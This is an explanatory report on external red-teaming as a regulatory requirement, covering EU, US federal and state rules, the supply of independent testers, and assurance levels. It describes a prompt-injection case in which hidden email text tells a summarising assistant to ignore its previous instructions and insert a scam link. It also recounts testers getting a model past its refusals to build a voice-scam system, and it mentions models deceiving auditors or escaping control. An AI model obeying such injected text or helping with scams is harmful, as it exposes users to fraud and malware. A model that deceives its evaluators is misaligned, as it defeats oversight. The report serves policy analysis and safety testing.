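# External red-teaming of AI models as a requirement: why testing regimes struggle to scale

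## What external red-teaming is and what a testing regime asks of it

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model, or a product built on one, to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. In external red-teaming, the attacker is someone outside the developer, such as a company, a nonprofit, an academic group or a government institute. Governments and codes of practice increasingly call for such tests before or after a model's release. A testing regime consists of the rules, testers, procedures and consequences.

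Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give an example from their work at Microsoft in which a tester attacks an assistant that summarises a user's email. The tester plays a scammer and sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and print a link. The summary may then include the link, because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from text they are only supposed to process. In a test the link can lead to an empty page, but a real scammer could put malware behind it. The tester records the system, the kind of attacker, the steps, the weakness and the damage that could follow.

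A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, so anyone can run the same one on a hundred models and rank them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is different, because a benchmark only measures harms that somebody has already thought of. For instance, their team wanted to know whether newer models had become persuasive enough to be useful to fraudsters. They used prompts to get one past its trained refusals, connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and built a system that could run a voice scam from start to finish, a harm that a benchmark could only have covered afterwards.

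The border has blurred, though. Testers now often use one AI model to write the attacks and another to judge whether they worked, and report the share that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people rank models and attack methods by these percentages, which often cannot support the ranking.

An audit checks whether a company followed its rules and procedures, and the auditor may read documents and interview staff without ever prompting the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from the older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading AI policies, also uses separate five-step scales for whether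 a policy mandates independent audits and how precisely it specifies red-teaming, so a country could score well on the first and badly on the second.

Certification is a formal statement, based on explicit criteria, that a model or company has met a requirement. A certifier might combine red-teaming, benchmarks and audits, but it first needs criteria for deciding which results count as a pass.

### Where the practice came from

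The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea from there to the Cold War simulations of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon created units to challenge the assumptions of planners and analysts. Majumdar and colleagues think that AI developers inherited the narrower half of this tradition, looking for flaws in a finished model but seldom asking whether anyone should build it or what happens once people rely on it.

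A red team attacking a computer network usually has a definite target, such as unauthorised access to a particular system, and can tell whether it succeeded. After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described AI red-teaming as fuzzier, with open questions about what it means to "break" a model and what counts as a failure. Participants agreed that there were no best practices for it.

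By then red-teaming had become a policy tool. In July 2023 several AI companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promising internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then available. The tests were to cover weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), cyberattacks, models' use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the companies already red-teamed their systems internally, but they had never all agreed to let outside experts test them before release.

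President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) followed in October. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in security, since the testers did not have to act as adversaries. The order also called for evaluations that were "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized", a demanding standard for an activity it defined so loosely. Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was concrete enough to build regulation on, or whether it was "the stuff of vibes". The definition left open which behaviours a test should catch, who should take part and with what resources, and what should happen to the findings.

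President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its demands that testers look for whatever might be wrong and that they do so in a standard, repeatable way are still in tension wherever a government asks for red-teaming.

### Who wants what from a test

The four parties with a stake in a test want different things from it. The developer wants to learn about failures in time to fix them. CSET notes that commercial developers may care most about product safety, which can mean anything from preventing false answers to keeping banned content out. They also have reasons to keep test details private, because publishing them can reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

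External testers want a model close enough to the real product that their findings apply to it, enough documentation to avoid rediscovering known problems, and freedom to choose their methods. Regulators have to act on the results and defend their actions afterwards, perhaps against a company that disagrees. Government national security bodies may care mainly about society-wide harm and have little interest in whether a chatbot is rude.

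The public mostly wants to know whether the product is safe, which is the question red-teaming answers worst. CSET observes that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, when the exercise only tries to measure how safe it is. Companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes concerns that some of this is "security theater", more performance than substance. One response is to involve the public in testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found broad support among AI professionals for large-scale testing by third parties, but few attempts to organise it.

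Although the developer knows the model best, an obvious reason to bring in outsiders is their independence. A company that organises its own exercise decides which harms to look for, who looks and what to do with the results, and its blind spots shape all of those choices. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two ways to use independent assessors. They can check the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests or by examining whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Or they can test the same safety claim with a different method. If the two methods agree, that is stronger evidence than getting the same result twice from one method.

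Expertise is the more practical reason. Few AI companies employ leading specialists in every field where a model might cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biosecurity experts who notice a dangerous use that AI researchers would miss. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most employees who red-team have limited knowledge of linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is done in English.

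The remaining reason for external red-teaming is trust, since a statement that a model is safe carries more weight from someone who does not sell it. Developers seem to accept this, as the companies behind the 2023 commitments named public confidence as one purpose of red-teaming. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that leading laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies under test, is predictably more guarded. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work.

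### Looking for failures and giving a verdict

When a tester gets a model to do something it should refuse, a single well-documented transcript is enough to show that the weakness exists. A tester who finds no weakness has shown only that these people didn't find one with the tools and time they had. More effort makes a clean result more convincing, but it can't prove that the model has no weaknesses, because nobody can try every possible input. CSET therefore advises treating a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what could happen under specific conditions.

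Exploratory red-teaming aims to find failures that the developer can repair, and a team may make its best finding by departing from its plan. But a regulator has to assess competing companies' models, and each company will want to know why it got the result it did. A regulatory test, or one that supports a certification, therefore has to produce comparable results for every model. It also has to produce them by a deadline and lead to a consequence, such as permission to release the model or an order to change it.

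Of a testing regime's requirements, comparability is the one exploratory work meets least well. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a mix of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round, while others ran several and used the first results to decide where to look next. Some teams were hand-picked experts with open-ended time, and others were crowds with limited time. In one of the crowd exercises, testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Organisers published specific examples of their findings in only half of the cases. The companies disclosed only part of their work, so their undisclosed practice may have been more uniform, but a regulator could not have known that.

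Suppose five biologists spend three weeks on one model and report two failures, while two hundred volunteers spend an afternoon on another and report ninety. These counts don't show which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The comparison would be useless even if both figures were accurate.

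Deadlines and consequences also make required testing harder. An exploratory team can spend another two weeks on a promising lead, but a company with a launch date will object if a regulator does the same. And once a finding can stop a release, the developer has a reason to volunteer less about the model's weaknesses.

Standardising the attacks, the hours and the pass mark would make red-teaming a benchmark, with a benchmark's weaknesses. A fixed list of attacks will miss any harm that its designers did not foresee. It also becomes less useful over time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where a development team trains a new version of a system on data that includes the test questions, after which the old and new scores are no longer comparable. It seems to me that a regime needs a fixed part for comparison and an open part in which testers search for new harms, and that its designers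 have to decide beforehand how an unexpected finding from the open part can affect a release.

### What it means to scale

The amount of testing a regime needs is, roughly, a product of four quantities:

developers × releases per developer × risk areas × depth of testing

Depth here means the effort that testers put into one risk area of one release, measured, for instance, in days of expert work. Scaling means keeping up as the numbers of developers, releases and risk areas grow and the required depth increases. The total workload is the product of these four quantities, so modest growth in each can increase it quickly. In an invented example, ten developers each make four releases a year, and testers spend twenty expert-days on each of the five risk areas in the 2023 commitments for every release. That takes 4,000 expert-days a year, or about eighteen people working full time. If developers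 release twice as often and the tests need twice the depth, the total rises to 16,000 days, which requires more than seventy people with the right expertise.

The formula overstates the work in some cases. Testers can reuse tools, and not every model needs every test. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to decode an elaborately encoded attack, and may contain too little knowledge about weapons for that risk to need checking. Even so, Microsoft's in-house team had completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. The growing number and complexity of those products had made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built software to automate part of the work. An external tester also has to negotiate for access that an in-house team often already has.

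Each test also involves a series of steps, and a delay at any of them holds up the rest:

1. A government or standards body writes the requirement: which models it covers, which risks, and by when.
2. Someone chooses a tester with the right skills and enough independence from the developer.
3. The developer gives the tester access to the model, along with information and time.
4. The two sides agree on the scope of the test and on how to keep it from causing harm outside.
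5. The testers attack the model and record what they did, in enough detail for others to repeat it and compare the results.
6. The developer or regulator weighs the findings and decides whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it, change it or withdraw it.
7. When the model or its safeguards change, someone decides whether the old result still holds. If it does not, the work goes back to step 3, or to step 2 if the tester has moved on.

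## What current laws and codes require

By December 2026 the European Union, the US federal government and several American states had written rules relevant to outside testing of advanced AI models. Most of these rules apply only to the largest models, which lawmakers identify by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can fall under the European testing duty but outside all three state laws.

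A developer knows this figure before anyone tests the model, which makes it convenient for lawmakers, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The US federal government instead looks at how good a model is at hacking, which requires testing the model.

### Europe's duty to attack one's own model

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause wide-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate other models with comparable capabilities.

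Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. These requirements have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while models on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

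Article 55 does not require the attackers to be outsiders. The Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", and its list of required technical documents covers "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. A company can therefore comply using only its own employees, if their testing is good enough and the company keeps a record of it.

The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet Article 55, while others have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Most of the leading Western developers signed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing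 rules, and Meta declined to sign.

Appendix 3.5 of that chapter commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own evaluations. Under the Code, every signatory must examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must finish its risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and it reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. External evaluation is not required if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if the company searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator.

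Even this duty does not strictly require outsiders to red-team the model. The Code lists red-teaming as one method of evaluation, along with question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and an outside evaluator might use only some of these. But a company whose case for release rests on its safeguards would have trouble defending an evaluation in which nobody tried to break them.

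Under the Code, the developer also picks the evaluator. This makes the Code easier to run than a system in which the AI Office assigns testers to every model, because the office doesn't need a large staff and developers don't have to wait in a queue. But each company negotiates its own tests, so two companies can both comply even if their evaluations can't be compared.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

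Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the Commission conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models. It can do so when the information it has gathered from a developer is not enough to judge compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

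Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "may" evaluate large models but is not required to. The Act sets no schedule or minimum number for these evaluations, so the Commission could test every large model or none.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, sets out the access the European Commission can demand if it tests a model. A request must specify the technical means and a deadline, and it can set minimum connection speeds to prevent delays. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can range from an API (the interface through which other software queries a model) to the source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and the infrastructure it runs on. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system while they interact with it, and they can ask for every level of access that the company's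 own employees have. This can amount to what security testers call white-box access. The developer must also ensure that no technical restriction materially hinders the evaluation.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the developer could read the evaluators' prompts and train the next version of its model on them.

The European Commission can send its own staff or appoint outside experts. It normally publishes a call for applications, and it can keep a list of experts and appoint from it without a new competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procedure for buying services. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer or one of its competitors over at least the previous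 twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence or the expert fails to protect confidential information.

It is less clear whether the Commission can do any of this before a model is on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before launch. This suggests that most evaluations will happen after launch, when people are already using the model.

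If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. Such an order requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming test result is therefore not enough for an emergency order unless it also points to a broken rule.

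The power to fine developers of general-purpose models also began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine them for breaching the duties on testing, ignoring a measure it has requested, or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, were due to start the same day, but the EU postponed them.

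Fines are slow to impose because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and give access to the evidence. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period. A developer deciding whether to launch next month will probably treat a possible fine as a business risk rather than as a requirement to get permission.

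### The voluntary federal tests in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It deals with cyberattacks, whereas the Biden order he had revoked called for tests of many kinds of harm. Trump's order gave several departments and agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies first had to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides this in consultation with other officials. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

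They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that receive the model early, for instance to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. There is no minimum period of government access, and the release to partners may come well before the public one.

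The order requires the agencies to build benchmarks but does not mention attacking a model's safeguards. The agencies could red-team a model during the access period or only run their benchmarks. The order sets no penalty for a bad result and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls, a power outside the order, to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026.

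The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official confirming in early August that the framework was complete, but the government did not publish it. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the arrangement. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

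Keeping the hacking tasks secret makes sense, but there is much less reason to keep secret the rules on who takes part, how long a test lasts and what happens as a result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with the government. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, and 30 days is already short for testing a model.

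### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) take a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish information about their safety work. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

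Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies, assesses and reduces "catastrophic risks". When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none took part, the company can say so and still comply.

These laws can, however, make a voluntary promise binding. If a company's framework says that outside specialists will red-team every major model before release, skipping the testing breaks the law because the company has failed to follow its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. A cautious legal department might prefer to promise outside testing only "where appropriate", because a vague promise is harder to violate.

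### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third state law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on July 6, 2026, after the state's House passed it 110 to 0. The Act largely follows the California and New York model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

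Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no counterpart in California or New York. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as part of a broader move from disclosure to verification.

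The law's duties begin in two stages, so some accounts give 2027 as its starting date and others 2028. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law as a whole takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state, covering its ownership and contacts. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire its auditor.

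In 2027, developers will apparently have to summarise risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that Illinois will not yet require, because the law's section on transparency reports has no later starting date. The largest companies, however, will already have a framework under California's law.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. The company has to provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The law contains no explicit provision for access to the model itself. An auditor might argue that some part of the work requires such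 access, but the law does not require anyone to red-team a model.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model, and the company skips the test for one release. An auditor who looks for the biologists' contract or report will find neither and record a deviation. Now suppose the biologists did test the model and found that it gave dangerous help, and managers discussed the finding as the framework requires but released the model anyway. The auditor may find that the company followed its procedure, although the public would probably care much more about the second case.

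Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A poor report does not block a release. If a company commits a violation, for example by hiring no auditor or breaking its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

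Audits have also appeared at the federal level, but they are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls and to hire an external auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board is to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Checking that a control works could involve attacking it, which would go further than the Illinois audit, but the accord does not specify this.

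The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may arrive before the standards they are supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the companies have no deadline for completing the audits.

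### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on testing advanced models, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

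The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced the original version in the House on July 23, 2026, and that it was referred to committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. The bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

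The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before public release and also before a company used them internally, which no American rule now requires. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

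A testing regime's capacity depends heavily on whether it uses independent organisations or government evaluators. The number of independent testers could grow with demand, but somebody would have to check their quality and their ties to the companies. Government evaluators have clearer loyalties, but the government would have to recruit enough of them for every covered company. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast, though a new agency would need some of that time to hire.

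### Which rules compel an outsider to attack a model

The table sets out the position in December 2026, including the Illinois duties that have yet to start.

| Rule | Models covered | Who tests or checks | When | What they can demand | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer, with or without outsiders | From before release and throughout the model's life | Article 55 gives outside testers no rights | Commission measures, including withdrawal; fines for breaking the Act |
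| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | The same models, if the developer has signed | Independent evaluators whom the developer chooses | Before release, with two exceptions | Access, information and time under the Code | The developer must reduce an unacceptable risk before going ahead |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models that the Commission decides to examine | The Commission or its appointed experts | At the Commission's discretion, probably after release | Up to full employee-level access, including weights and code | Commission measures, including withdrawal; fines for breaking the Act |
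| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | The order sets no consequence |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Mainly models above 10^26 operations from companies with over $500 million in revenue | The developer, which discloses any outside role | Disclosure by the time of release | Neither law gives outside testers a right of access | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
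| Illinois SB 315 | As in California and New York | An independent auditor, who checks compliance | Every year from 2028 | Documents and other necessary materials | Penalties for violations, but no automatic block on release |

Suppose an American company finishes a very large model in early 2028 and wants to launch it in Europe and the United States on the same day. If it has signed the EU Code and neither exception applies, outside evaluators must test the model first. If it has not signed, Article 55 still requires it to red-team the model, but it can use its own staff if it can persuade the Commission that this is adequate. The American rules would require it to publish its framework and a transparency report and to hire an auditor for the year, but not to let outsiders red-team the model before launch.

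No law in force in the EU or the United States requires every developer of a very large model to have it red-teamed externally before release. China requires tests before public launch, but they follow a different design. The EU Code comes closest to a general requirement for external red-teaming, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the evaluators they can find.

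## Finding testers who are qualified and independent

The EU Code of Practice asks each signatory to find competent outside testers for four systemic risks, but there are few to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time to test the most advanced models. Testers also have to be independent of the developers, who supply much of the field's expertise and money.

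### Who can do the work today

Government institutes have some of the largest testing teams. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reports more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has far fewer resources. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

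The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A member country may still be unable to test a model by itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya had access to the models only through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. In the paper's account, independence depends partly on who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access.

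Nonprofits are smaller and tend to specialise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Apollo focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, focuses on biological risks. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. METR read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

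Specialist organisations such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards. Conventional security firms, which companies have hired for years to break into networks, could add many more testers, but fewer of them know the weaknesses specific to AI. Much of the testing also covers one model in isolation, so it misses attacks in which a criminal splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

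Universities are probably the largest untapped source of testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors extra training and paying them to join tests. Biologists, chemists and other subject experts can work as subcontractors to a lead organisation, which takes responsibility for the whole result.

Consultancies have also started to enter the field. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice. A firm of Accenture's size can hire quickly, but its new practice may have to criticise Anthropic, which helped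 create it.

The people in this field know one another well. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, moved to Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the inner workings of models, and became the lead author of the field's first standard for independent testing. Twelve of that standard's 26 authors also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends and a view of which AI risks matter. Even a financially independent tester can therefore miss the same problems as everyone else in that circle.

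### What would make a tester qualified

A biosecurity tester has to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to tell a working answer from a plausible one. They must also store the results securely. Few people can do all of this, so it makes more sense to qualify a team for a particular kind of test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend approving organisations for defined categories of work, so a group approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking ability.

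No licence of this kind exists yet. According to the same paper, as of November 2026 the field had no criteria for certifying AI evaluators and no institutions to certify them. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers organisations that audit AI management systems, but those audits examine a company's procedures and don't require skill at attacking a model.

An exam would help identify qualified testers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate, perhaps with periodic renewal, and practical tests like those that forensic laboratories use. An examiner could add simulated cases to a tester's normal workload to see whether the tester does as well without knowing it's a test. For red-teaming, an examiner might plant known weaknesses in a model and count how many a candidate finds.

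But passing would show only that a tester can apply a method, not that the method supports the conclusion. A tester could run five hundred standard attacks flawlessly and still have no basis for saying that the safeguards would withstand a hostile government. Some of the questions that regulators want answered have no validated method. The planted weaknesses would also have to change as models and attacks change, or candidates would be preparing for an outdated test.

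American states have begun to approve testers. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, creates a state designation for organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to hire them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five approved organisations, and companies that pass their checks can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Illinois requires its auditors to be competent but does not name a body to assess their competence.

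### The AEF-1 standard and the assurance levels

Testers have meanwhile written rules of their own. The notice for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, along with a new standard. The network began in December 2025 with eight members, all based in the United States or the United Kingdom. Its standard, AEF-1, by Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues describe these provisions:

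- The tester's payment cannot depend on the result.
- The tester discloses possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- People who own shares directly in the developer, or whose immediate family does, do not take part.
- The tester chooses the methods, including what to measure and what counts as a failure, and doesn't merely confirm the developer's own approach.
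- The tester and developer disclose who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

These conditions cover how a test is run, and an incompetent tester could meet most of them. They also leave the developer free to choose and pay the tester. Their main benefit is to show readers how much freedom the tester had. A report that lists three days of restricted access is easier to judge than one that only names a respected laboratory.

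Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outside assessment can justify. They call these assessments audits, but use the term more broadly than the Illinois law does, because their auditors also attack the models.

| Level | Length and methods | What could escape notice | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; limited red-teaming | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team that discloses its conflicts |
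| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; a partial view of the model's internals; staff interviews; extensive red-teaming | Problems in systems that the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations with several sources of revenue and waiting periods for staff who change sides |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several accredited organisations that the developer does not pay |
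| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Accredited organisations, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, a tester might conclude that three weeks of work produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The tester would largely be trusting the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment, and that the two highest levels would not be feasible before 2027.

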